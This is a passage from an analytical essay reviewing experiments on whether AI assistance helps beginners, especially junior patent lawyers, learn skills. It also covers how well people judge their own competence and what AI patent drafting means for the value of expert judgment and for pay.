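The evidence from the essays is weaker. Graders gave the AI group's later essays higher marks for style (by 0.30 SD) and for relevance to the question (by 0.26 SD). Their overall quality was 0.20 SD higher, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Accuracy, evidence and organization did not clearly improve either.

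Contractor and Reyes then used the chat logs to compare ways of using AI. About half of the users had worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. In the unaided essays a week later, the first group scored 0.22 SD higher than the control group in overall quality, and the second only 0.02 SD higher. This fits the idea that students learn from AI's explanations but not from having it write for them. However, the two groups probably had only about 35 and 23 students, so even the larger gain could be due to chance. The students also chose how to use AI, and those who had it do the work spent less time on the task, so they may have been less interested.

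The experiment closest to the situation of junior lawyers is the Minnesota trial that Daniel Schwarcz discussed on the American Arbitration Association's podcast. He and three other law professors ran it with about 100 second- and third-year students, whom he considers good stand-ins for lawyers in their first or second year at a firm. The students played associates whose boss wanted a summary of the law on restrictions that stay attached to an object when someone sells it, an obscure subject. They had 75 minutes and five sources. Half of them, chosen at random, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and were told to read the sources themselves, check the AI's summary against them and ask it follow-up questions.

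The professors then took the AI away. The students answered six multiple-choice questions without notes and spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the law to a new client's problem. The students who had used AI did better on this memo, although the professors had predicted the opposite in a plan they registered beforehand.

Schwarcz's explanation is that AI helped the students understand the law. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, AI had improved their first memos, which summarized the law, by 50 to 70 percent. When the professors compared students whose first memos were equally good, the AI users' advantage on the second memo disappeared.

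But the students still had their first memos when they wrote the second, as Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* points out. Students who had used AI therefore had better notes, and could have written better memos without understanding the law any better. Adjusting for the quality of the first memo can't separate the two explanations, because the advantage would disappear under either one. The only test without notes, a set of multiple-choice questions, favors the explanation that the students simply had better notes. The average scores were practically identical, at 3.86 and 3.88 out of six, according to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas.

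The trial is still reassuring, because the AI users finished the first memo sooner and apparently understood the material about as well as the others. But a modest difference could easily go undetected with six questions, and the whole experiment took only about three hours. A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) also objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, the professors had tested the time limit beforehand, and the control group used 69 minutes on average. He agreed that the tasks were artificial, since partners don't usually supply the sources or explain how to use AI.

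### Which people learned the most

Autor's claim is about gaps in skill, so it matters who learned as well as whether anyone did. Like the experiments that found harm, these experiments can compare stronger beginners with weaker ones but not novices with experts, and their results differ.

Lira and colleagues found no sign that people's initial writing skill affected how much they learned from AI. At Middlebury, students in the bottom quarter by college grades or admission-test scores gained almost nothing on the first test, while those in the second-highest quarter by admission-test scores gained 0.40 SD. This pattern seems to fit Autor's claim but may be due to chance, because each quarter has only about 53 students and the margin of error is roughly ±0.5 SD.

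Evidence from chess suggests that a machine can also help weaker players more. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains among lower-rated players. But a chess computer takes the opponent's place, so the learner still has to choose every move.

Yao's own study follows 10,419 programmers over years instead of hours. They use Codeforces, a website for practicing and competing at programming, where nobody enforces limits on AI. Some also reached elite contests that ban it. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so looked for likely signs of it in their practice: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick corrections.

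Among users who did not appear in the elite contests, those with stronger traces of AI improved more slowly. Traces one standard deviation stronger went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a shortfall of roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Elite users showed no clear slowdown. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the finals of the main university contest, a shift toward AI-like practice went with somewhat better team scores, though that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Yao interprets this to mean that AI-free qualifying rounds select people who use AI to help them practice and exclude those who have it do the practice for them.

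This resembles Autor's pattern, with the strongest gaining and the rest falling behind, but it is weak evidence that AI was the cause. Programmers who solve more problems at the first attempt may be using AI, or they may just have become better programmers. Better programming would also explain why finalists who began solving more problems at the first attempt scored well. The contest scores are also for teams, so they are a poor measure of any one person's skill.

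### What differed from the experiments that found harm

On average, the randomized evidence mildly favors AI. Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 other estimates from 13 experiments and calculate an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Individual results range from clear losses to clear gains, so the average is a poor guide for deciding how to use AI. The differences among the experiments are more useful, but researchers have tested only some of those differences by randomizing them.

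| What differed | Did researchers randomize it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an AI example or practicing alone | Yes, for cover letters | The example taught more |
| Getting hints or full answers | Yes, in the Turkish school, but accuracy differed too | Only full answers did detectable harm |
| Feedback from AI or from human editors | Yes, for cover letters | AI did slightly better on the scores, and no better with human judges |
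| Asking for explanations or for text | No, students chose | Explanations looked better |
| Type of task | No | Gains in writing and diagnosis; mixed results in coding |
| Delay before the unaided test | No | Some gains lasted a day or a week; nobody retested the losses |

The first two results seem to conflict, since an AI-written letter is a full answer. They may differ because a reader can see a letter's short sentences and the order of its points and imitate them, but can't learn how to divide fractions from seeing the answer 1½. Lira and colleagues suggest much the same about mathematics and programming, but nobody has tested it by comparing the two kinds of answer in one experiment.

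The experiments probably also differ in how much people would have learned without AI. The cover-letter writers learned nothing measurable from practicing alone, and the medical trainees apparently diagnosed scan after scan without finding out which ones they had got right. In both cases, AI had little useful practice to replace. The developers learning Trio got an error message whenever their program failed, and the people working on fractions saw the correct solution after each attempt. AI may teach beginners the most where they would otherwise get little feedback, and harm their learning the most where they would get plenty. If so, a junior lawyer whose boss marks up every draft would lose more by using AI than one whose drafts come back without comment. This is a guess, but a hospital could test it by telling half of the trainees who work without AI the correct diagnosis after each scan.

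It is also unclear whether people should try a task before they see the AI's version. Lira and colleagues cite earlier research in which trying first led to more learning than using AI first. In one of their own experiments, with 2,997 people, everyone wrote a letter alone and improved it the next day with help from AI, a professional editor or Google Search. The model scored the AI users' later, unaided letters 0.20 SD higher than those of the people with editors and 0.46 SD higher than those of the people with Google. But everyone tried first, so the experiment didn't test whether that helped. A first attempt isn't essential, since people in the other cover-letter experiments learned from AI without one.

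Results differ even within programming, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation. Developers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less with AI, while Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which people who had learned with AI were 0.41 standard deviations better at modifying code a week later.

The delay before the test matters when applying these results to a career. The experiments that found harm tested people within minutes, and some studies that tested people later had too few participants. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial of three kinds of AI help for students preparing for a bar exam, retested only 18 students per group after about four weeks. With groups that small, researchers would usually miss any difference below about 0.9 SD.

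### How a beginner could work

The best-supported practice is to study a good example closely and then do a similar task alone. A junior patent lawyer could ask AI to rewrite one of his claims according to three rules his firm cares about, work out how each change follows from a rule, and then write the next claim without help. The cover-letter experiments gave participants a lesson on the principles, then an example, then a task to attempt without help. He should get the rules from a senior colleague or a textbook, because if the AI is wrong, he will learn the wrong lesson from its example.

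When AI offers a judgment instead of a text, he should keep the evidence in view and decide for himself, as the medical trainees did. If it calls a claim too broad, he can reread the claim and the older inventions it might cover before agreeing. Writing down his own answer first would make it harder for him to fool himself, though the trainees learned without doing so.

For an unfamiliar subject, he should ask for explanations and also read the sources. The Middlebury students with AI spent about 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching, which may be why they learned more. But in the laboratory they had little else to do with the time AI saved them. Contractor and Reyes warn that students who use AI to finish sooner could learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute. A junior who saves an hour on a draft and spends none of it on the subject therefore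 has no reason to expect the learning gains the Middlebury students had.

In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz similarly advises using AI for narrow, well-defined parts of a project, and only where you can assess and explain its reasoning. But he bans AI for his first-year students because he thinks they need to learn to question an argument before they can question an AI's, though he admits he has no data on this.

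He also advises against relying on AI when tired or short of time. At the end of the Minnesota trial, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with AI. The weakest memos improved by up to two points, while some of the best lost as many as eight. Part of this is probably chance, since a memo with an unusually high mark tends to get a lower one the next time anyway. But Schwarcz suspects that the tired students accepted changes that made their wording less precise. A junior with a good draft and 20 minutes left could ask AI to list possible problems and make any corrections himself.

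## The illusion of competence: how good output misleads the person who made it

Advice on learning from AI helps only people who realize they still have something to learn. Autor's warning about an "illusion of competence" was meant for young professionals who don't realize this because their work looks good. Psychologists used the phrase long before chatbots existed.

### Why a visible answer feels known

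Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork explained one such illusion in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (2005). People studied pairs of words and estimated how likely they were to recall the second word when later shown only the first. Some pairs are strongly linked in only one direction. "Kitten" makes most people think of "cat", but "cat" is more likely to make them think of "dog". Someone who studies the pair "cat, kitten" sees how well the words fit and expects to remember them. At the test she sees "cat" alone, and "kitten" doesn't come to mind.

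People were much too optimistic about these backward pairs. Koriat and Bjork argue that this happens because people judge their knowledge while the answer is in front of them, and don't allow enough for not having it later.

A junior patent lawyer can make the same mistake. Suppose an AI tool changes "a metal spring" in his claim to "a spring" and explains that competitors could avoid the original claim by using plastic. The reason is obvious once he has seen it, so he assumes he would have caught the problem himself. But on his next draft he will see only "a metal spring", with no sign that "metal" is a mistake.

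A textbook with worked solutions can mislead a student in the same way, so the illusion doesn't require AI, though AI could make it stronger.

### What AI might add

Struggling to write a paragraph about a subject can show people that they don't know it well. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent AI answers weaken these signals of difficulty, especially for novices. But an easy answer should mislead people about their own ability only if they lose track of who produced it.

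It is easier to mistake AI's work for your own than a textbook's. If a lawyer prompts a tool for a paragraph, cuts two sentences and rewrites a third, it is hard to say whose paragraph it is. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* compared how involved 20 professionals said they usually stay when working with AI with how involved researchers judged them to be during a data-analysis task, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 12 novices, seven claimed more involvement than the researchers saw, and none claimed less. Of the eight experts, three claimed more and five claimed less. One designer gave himself a 4 but got a 2, having sent the AI only two prompts in the whole session. Some of the gap may arise because people were describing their usual work and the task was unfamiliar. Still, only four of the 20 changed their rating afterward.

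AI can also spare people the failed attempt that would have corrected them. A junior whose claim comes back heavily marked up learns about both claims and his own ability. In follow-up experiments, Koriat and Bjork found that the illusion shrank when people took a test and then studied again. The developers who learned Trio without AI got a similar correction from their error messages, while those with AI saw fewer errors.

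### How people rate themselves after using AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test and asked them afterward how many they had solved. The 246 people in the first study had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. The second study added a group without AI, and the researchers promised both groups a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

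| | Average score (out of 20) | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by about as much as people without it. The ChatGPT group's average score was 3.6 points higher than the other group's, and its average guess was 3.5 points higher. The two groups may not be perfectly comparable, because the researchers kept 245 of the 250 people with ChatGPT but only 207 of the 250 without it, mostly excluding those who finished too fast. In the first study, AI users looked more biased than people without AI, but that comparison group came from someone else's earlier research.

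ChatGPT also didn't seem to affect how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62 percent of the time with ChatGPT and 61 percent without it. Random confidence ratings would give 50 percent. People who said they understood AI well overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

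All of these guesses are about assisted performance, whereas an illusion of competence, in Autor's sense, is about unaided skill. In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many of the 20 problems they could solve without AI. The answer was 11.6 both before and after the task. People without AI averaged 9.5 in the earlier research, so the participants probably overrated their unaided ability by about two points, but using ChatGPT didn't make this worse. If anything, they gave ChatGPT too much credit, because they thought it had added almost five points when it had probably added three or four.

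This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people mistake an AI's ability for their own. But the session lasted only about 42 minutes, and ChatGPT was in a separate window next to the problems, so it was obvious which answers were ChatGPT's. Someone who has spent three months writing with a tool inside her own documents might find it harder to tell which work is the tool's.

The Turkish high-school experiment suggests the opposite. In a survey after the exam, students who had practiced with the answer-giving chatbot did not think they had learned less than their classmates, although their exam scores were lower. Students who had used the hint-giving tutor thought it had improved their exam performance, but it hadn't. These students were judging their own unaided work after practicing with AI, which is close to the situation Autor warned about.

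*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found instead that 704 people who predicted their scores on a six-question final test did better, on average, than they expected. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 of a question, and those with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The AI users were a little more optimistic relative to their results, but the differences among the experiment's five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

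These experiments show that people often misjudge how well they did, with or without AI. It is unclear whether AI makes them worse at judging their own skill.

### When AI replaces "I don't know"

A junior lawyer who realizes that he doesn't know something can ask a senior colleague. He may never realize this if an AI tool has already given him an answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six hard questions about details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. In the last experiment, some participants automatically saw an AI's answer. People without AI declined to answer 35 percent of the questions, while those who saw the AI's answers declined 1 percent. The share of correct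 answers was 27 percent without AI and 7 percent with it.

The AI did so much damage because the researchers deliberately chose details that are hard to find in online text and a model that got them wrong almost every time. The experiment therefore can't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, where the advice is usually much better. The participants didn't know the advice was bad, and accepting an AI's answer about a film is normally sensible.

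Participants were more careful when they had money at stake. When the researchers paid ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, people who saw the AI's answers declined 7 percent of the questions and got 14 percent right. People without AI still declined far more, 39 percent, under the same rule. A lawyer with more at stake might be more cautious, but nobody has tested this with large stakes.

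In an earlier experiment in the series, people with access to AI rated their confidence in their answers at an average of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. This doesn't by itself show an illusion of competence, because people could have trusted the AI's answers while knowing that they had no idea themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work that is closer to Autor's concern, in which people who had searched the internet overrated how well they could explain things. Their own experiments didn't ask people what they would have known without AI.

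### What it costs to misjudge yourself

People who misjudge their own ability can make worse decisions even while the AI is available, because they have to decide when to overrule it. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two thirds of the participants, chosen at random, saw an AI system's estimate for half of the photographs.

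People's answers on the photographs without AI estimates showed how accurate they were alone and how well they judged their own accuracy. Someone who is 75 percent sure on average but right only 65 percent of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A person is well calibrated if this gap is close to zero. When people worked alone, about 80 percent of them were overconfident, and the average gap was 10.6 points.

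The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent. The table uses the researchers' estimates to show the gain for people one standard deviation above or below average in ability and in calibration.

| Gain from AI (percentage points) | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| High ability | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The people who gained the most from the AI's help were bad at the task and knew it. Overconfident people lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they trusted their own impression instead. The AI was better at the task than about 94 percent of people working alone, and 68 percent of those who had its help would have done better by copying its estimates.

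Better self-knowledge might also help AI narrow performance gaps further. Without AI, a person at the 75th percentile was 5.8 points more accurate than one at the 25th. AI reduced this gap to 3.9 points, and Caplin and colleagues calculate that it would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. This assumes that calibration caused the larger gains, but the researchers randomized only the AI, and well-calibrated people may have gained more because they were also more careful. Calibration also seems to matter among professionals. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyzed data on 227 radiologists and found that those who were less accurate alone improved more with AI, a pattern that became clear only after adjusting for calibration.

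The overconfident people in the photograph experiment relied on AI too little, whereas Autor was worried about people who rely on it and then overrate themselves. A beginner could make both mistakes at different times.

### Finished work that its maker can't explain

The data-analysis task in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* shows how a finished product can hide a serious mistake. The 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI coding agent that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not include who had left, as participants were told in the instructions, so they had to construct a substitute.

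Without guidance, the agent tended to build a circular prediction model. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a likely leaver, then trains a model to predict leavers from their working hours. The model's accuracy, above 90 percent, makes it look excellent, but it has learned only the agent's own definition and can't predict who will really leave.

Fifteen people got as far as training a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people, including four experts, noticed it. Two designers handed in notebooks (documents that combine code and results) with every required part, but they couldn't explain how their models worked and hadn't realized that the data didn't record who left.

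People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood it less. According to the study's summary, they were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who understood their work well averaged 62 percent on the graders' measure of validity, compared with 51 percent for the rest. Only 17 notebooks could be compared, so the difference may be due to chance.

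Some participants seem to have been misled. Those who had trusted AI more before the session were considerably more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but the graders did not rate their work more highly. Others were under no illusion about their abilities. One of the two designers with a complete notebook said that "to complete the task well is a different question entirely". Another designer, whose notebook was 63 percent complete, rated both her confidence and her understanding at 1 out of 5. She had relied on the AI because she knew she lacked the skill.

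### Whether the patent trial measured overconfidence

Autor's warning is partly about what junior lawyers believe, and the graders' marks don't measure whether a junior noticed any gap between his assisted drafts and his unaided reviewing. That part of the warning goes beyond the trial's data unless the researchers compare the marks with the self-assessments they planned to collect. If the wider spread in the juniors' scores is real, the lowest scorers' self-assessments would be especially useful. But with so few juniors, only a very large difference in overconfidence could be distinguished from chance.

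A future trial could easily measure the illusion by asking each lawyer, right after the unaided test, to guess the mark that the graders will give. The guess minus the real mark is the lawyer's overestimate. The illusion that AI causes is the average overestimate in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. The subtraction matters because, as the logic problems showed, people who have never used the tool may overrate themselves just as much.

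It is also unclear whether young professionals need the warning more than their bosses do. Among the ChatGPT users in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, the lowest scorers overestimated their results by about 4.5 points and the highest scorers by 1.7. Part of that difference is statistical, since someone who scores low through bad luck will seem to have guessed too high. Experience doesn't prevent such mistakes either. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* cites an experiment in which professional software developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

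### Whether young workers are complacent

Several surveys find young workers unhappy with AI and worried about it, which suggests that they are not complacent. Rogelberg, in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, reports on a survey of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28, led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In October 2025, 79 percent of respondents thought that AI makes people lazier, and 62 percent were concerned that it makes people less smart.

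Young workers are also less impressed than older workers by what AI does for their work. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,800 white-collar employees at American companies with at least 500 workers. The talent-services firm Seramount conducted the survey and counted everyone aged 29 or younger as Gen Z.

| Share who | Gen Z | Older workers |
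|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their current job | 58% | 60% to 67% |
| Say it helps them work more efficiently | 30% | About half |
| Worry that using it makes others question their skills | 22% | 8% to 10% |
| Feel comfortable admitting they used it for a task | 27% | 47% to 53% |

In the same survey, 41 percent of Gen Z workers said AI improves the quality of their work, compared with 56 percent of Gen X, the generation now in its mid-forties to early sixties. If good output misleads people, the older group has more reason to be misled, but it also has more experience to check the output against.

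These answers make it hard to describe Gen Z as complacent, but they don't rule out an illusion of competence. The first survey's questions were about people in general, and a young lawyer can believe that AI makes people lazy while taking his AI-assisted draft as proof of his own talent. The worry in Seramount's survey is about reputation, not learning. Neither survey measured whether people could accurately predict how well they would work without AI. Seramount also compared workers by age, not by experience, so its results can't separate being young from being new to a job.

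The worry about reputation is reasonable. Lin cites four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, in which people judged employees who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got other kinds of help. But if young workers respond by hiding their AI use, they may lose a useful source of correction. A senior lawyer who doesn't know that AI wrote the best paragraph in a draft may praise the junior for it, and the junior may think the praise is deserved.

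## What unaided judgment is worth when AI is always available

A law firm that has bought an AI tool is unlikely to take it away from its lawyers, so it mainly wants to know what they can do with it. By that measure, the juniors in the patent trial gained the most. Accountants have probably become worse at mental arithmetic since they got spreadsheets, and few of their clients mind. Someone could likewise accept every result in the trial and still think that no employer needs to care about Autor's skill gap.

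AI might also make the question irrelevant by writing the whole patent application. Firms would then need fewer people to work with the tool, however skilled they were.

### How well AI drafts patents by itself

In October 2026, in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Blind judging limits the effect of any prejudice for or against AI. But both companies develop AI, and the better of two drafts may still not be ready to file. Also, if an experienced lawyer told the AI what to claim, part of the drafts' quality came from that lawyer.

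Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric got a similar result in *Vibe Patenting*, but with an AI judge. AI systems turned ten scientific reports into more than 100 patent drafts, and the judge scored most of the systems higher than a skilled human drafter. A patent attorney then independently scored 22 of the drafts. The AI judge's scores correlated strongly with the attorney's for the quality of the figures (0.83) but hardly at all for the strength of the claims (0.10) or readiness to file (0.21). With only 22 drafts, the true correlation for claims could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. The judge's claim scores were also close to the attorney's on average, so the drafts may have differed too little to rank. Still, the study gives little reason to trust an AI judge on claims.

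*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a wider range of patent work, using 27 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it.

| Task | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an application from an inventor's material | Drafts that met the quality threshold | 76.7% |
| Find older patents that could show an invention isn't new | Known relevant patents found | 42.3% |
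| Find the patents a product might infringe | Cases with every known patent found and marked high-risk | 55.0% |
| Answer a patent examiner's objections | Responses that met the quality threshold | 22.5% |

On the last task, 21 of the 27 combinations produced no acceptable response. The drafts were much better, and with one of the software setups every model got full marks for the form of the description. The drafts were weakest on the dependent claims, where the models scored 41 to 53 out of 100 with the same setup.

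Hu and colleagues work for PatSnap, which sells patent software, and they used an AI judge to score the drafts and responses. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, was from a newer generation than the OpenAI model they tested, so the best systems can probably do better by now. The main results don't compare the AI systems with human lawyers. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in two years, but they suggest which parts of the job it is learning first.

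### Why the tool's user still needs judgment

At a success rate of 77 percent, nearly one draft in four fails, and the failures aren't labeled. A lawyer who can recognize them uses that ability every time she decides whether to accept the tool's text, so unaided skill is valuable even to a firm whose tool never breaks down.

How valuable it is depends on how often the AI makes serious mistakes and how much they cost. Suppose a draft has a serious error with probability *p*, a senior lawyer would catch it with probability *s*, a junior would catch it with probability *j*, and missing it costs *L*. Having the senior review the draft instead of the junior then saves, on average,

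*p* × (*s* − *j*) × *L*

The table uses invented figures in which the senior catches 80 percent of errors, the junior catches 30 percent, and a missed error costs $50,000.

| Drafts with a serious error | Expected loss, junior reviews | Expected loss, senior reviews | Saving from using the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 5% | $1,750 | $500 | $1,250 |
| 1% | $350 | $100 | $250 |

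If the senior's review costs $1,000 more than the junior's, it is worth paying for when 5 percent of drafts have a serious error, but not when 1 percent do. The senior lawyer's judgment loses most of its value when the error rate falls, even though her skill hasn't changed. For a drug patent on which a missed error would cost $10 million, however, her review would still save $50,000 on average at the 1 percent error rate. As AI improves, expert review should therefore stop being worth its price for routine patents long before it does for important ones.

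The formula leaves out the mistakes that reviewers can introduce by overruling an AI that was right. In the experiment on guessing ages from photographs, most people with AI help would have done better by copying the AI's estimates. Once AI is better than its user at both the work and the checking, the user's judgment can make the result worse.

A firm might also have a second AI check the first. In *In re Mitchell*, Kline (2026) describes how patent attorney Brian Mitchell used one AI tool to propose what the words of some patent claims meant and another to review the proposals, but wrong citations still reached the court. One case can't show how often a second AI fails, but it does illustrate that two AI tools can miss the same error, in which case the second adds less protection than its accuracy would suggest.

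The case is weaker evidence for the value of expert judgment than it seems. The false citations were to the patent's own record, so a careful beginner could have caught them by looking for the quoted passages in the documents. An expert is more useful for errors that can't be found by checking documents, such as a patent claim that is accurate and clear but too narrow to stop a competitor.

A lawyer also has to find out what to put in the draft. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* tested how well AI models write applications from plain-English descriptions of inventions. The researchers ensured that each description contained enough technical information, and treated getting missing information from an inventor as a separate problem. An inventor may describe a mug whose lid shuts with a spring and never mention that a magnet would work too. A lawyer who asks about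 other ways to close the lid can protect both versions. An AI system could ask the same question, but a test that supplies complete descriptions can't show whether it would.

The patent trial's unaided test is closer to this kind of work than the objection implies, because the lawyers had to correct a draft that AI had written. The main difference is that future reviewers will probably have AI to help them. A better test for employers would give every lawyer an AI reviewer at the end of the three months, then measure whether those who had spent the time with InFlow caught more errors. If AI also brought juniors and seniors to the same level at reviewing, the gap in their unaided skill would matter much less.

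### Who answers for the filing

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) doesn't prohibit lawyers from using AI to prepare applications. In its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), it concluded that its existing rules covered the risks. The lawyer who signs a filing must make a reasonable inquiry into whether its contents are accurate, and relying on an AI tool's accuracy doesn't count as one. Lawyers also have a duty of candor to the office, and Nordqvist notes that they must protect confidential information when they use outside tools.

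The guidance took effect on April 11, 2024, and still seems to be in force. A February 2026 update to Werner (2024), *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Issues Guidance on AI*, confirmed that it remained in effect, and the office still listed it among its *Artificial intelligence resources* that April. Even if the office withdrew the guidance, the duties would remain, because they come from older rules that it only explains.

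The office has also begun to punish lawyers who neglect these duties. In August 2026 it publicly reprimanded Mitchell for the invented citations. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*, describes the reprimand as the office's first disciplinary order of this kind. The citations were in a chart for a lawsuit, not in a patent application, but the order is a similar warning to lawyers who file applications.

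These rules make a person responsible for each filing, but they don't guarantee work for many people. One senior lawyer could sign a whole department's AI-written applications if she had time to check them. Responsibility alone also doesn't make a lawyer skilled, and a junior who signs a draft he can't assess takes on a risk he can't reduce.

### Automating the simple part or the expert part

Whether AI makes the remaining human skill more valuable depends partly on which tasks it takes over. In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that require different levels of expertise. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people are qualified to do it and those who are can earn more. Pay falls if the machine takes over the expert tasks, because more people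 can do what is left.

Accounting clerks are an example of the first case. Suppose a clerk spends eight hours of a ten-hour job entering invoices and two hours working out why the accounts don't balance. A beginner can enter the invoices and is worth hiring for that. Once software enters them, an experienced clerk can finish five such jobs in ten hours, while the beginner has little left to offer. The firm employs fewer clerks and pays each one more.

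Inventory clerks are an example of the second. Suppose a clerk's hardest tasks are tracking stock, valuing it and deciding when to reorder, and software takes over all three. The clerk is left with counting boxes and putting them on shelves. Far more people can do that, so the warehouse can hire beginners and pay them less than it paid the previous clerks.

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on about four decades of changes in American occupations. They compared old and new job descriptions to see which tasks had disappeared, and used the rarity of the words in each task's description to estimate how much expertise it required. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed the simpler tasks, and the reverse happened where it had removed the expert tasks. This is good evidence that the type of task automated matters, although automation wasn't randomly assigned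 to occupations, and most of the machines involved were much less capable than today's AI.

The theory also depends on demand. If AI lets one accounting clerk do the work of five and customers don't want any more accounts balanced, four experienced clerks have to look for other work, and competition from them could hold down the fifth clerk's pay. Likewise, cheaper patents would raise the demand for patent lawyers' judgment only if companies filed many more.

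The patent office itself has automated a fairly simple part of its trademark work. In March 2026 it launched a tool that sorts applications into categories, a task that used to take several months, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). The office's attorneys still review the results. The acting trademark commissioner said that AI lets employees concentrate on questions that need experience and judgment. This describes the first case from the perspective of someone who already has the experience.

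In patent drafting, AI could make senior lawyers' judgment either more or less valuable. AI is already good at the structure and standard wording of an application, but worse at dependent claims and at arguing with examiners. For now, this makes patent law look more like the work of accounting clerks, with senior lawyers' judgment becoming more valuable and juniors losing the tasks they used to be hired for. If AI also learns to choose the claims, an engineer with little legal training might produce a good application, and the senior lawyer's advantage would shrink.

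The trial gives weak evidence for both outcomes. A client who pays only for a draft gets more from a junior with AI than from one without it, so the premium for experience should shrink. A client who pays for someone to judge the draft still has reason to prefer a senior, and the seniors in the trial appear to have improved at judging drafts. Autor's phrase covers both outcomes, but it doesn't predict which service clients will pay for.

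### Autor's hope for middle-class jobs

In a 2024 essay for Noema, Autor hoped that AI could open expert work to more people because it differs from earlier computers. Those computers took over routine office and factory work that had supported a large middle class. They also made professionals more productive by giving them easy access to information, but professionals still had to decide what to do with it. AI can help with that decision, so a worker with some training might handle cases that once needed a professional with much more.

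Autor's main example was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with additional training who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicine, tasks that once belonged to doctors. This occupation exists because nurses campaigned for it, universities trained people for it and states changed their laws to allow it, not because of AI. He argued that AI could support more jobs like this one if institutions made similar choices.

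Patent law already has a comparable occupation, the patent agent, who has scientific or technical training and has passed the patent office's exam but doesn't need a law degree. Agents can draft and file applications but can't represent clients in patent lawsuits. If AI helped more engineers do this work well, small companies might get cheaper patents and the engineers might get better jobs.

The patent trial doesn't contradict this part of Autor's argument. Junior lawyers wrote better drafts with AI, and their clients benefit from those drafts whether or not the lawyers become better reviewers. A nurse practitioner who uses AI for 20 years and never learns to work as a doctor may still have a much better job than she would have had without it.

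But the trial gives us less reason to assume that people will become experts by doing expert work with AI. In the essay's optimistic account, AI extends what workers can do, and we might expect them to keep some of that ability when they work without AI. The juniors' average result shows no sign of this, although it is too imprecise to rule it out. If workers' unaided skill doesn't grow, they could reach the middle of a profession with AI's help and struggle to advance further.

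Autor's work with Thompson raises a separate problem for the 2024 argument. A tool that lets many more people do an expert task should reduce what the task pays. A nurse who moves into better-paid work can still gain, even if the doctors she competes with lose. But if the tool does so much that nearly anyone can do the job, the pay may no longer support a middle-class life. AI therefore has to lower the barrier to expert work without removing it. Autor's condition that workers have "complementary knowledge" is such a barrier, which is one reason unaided skill still matters in his hopeful scenario.

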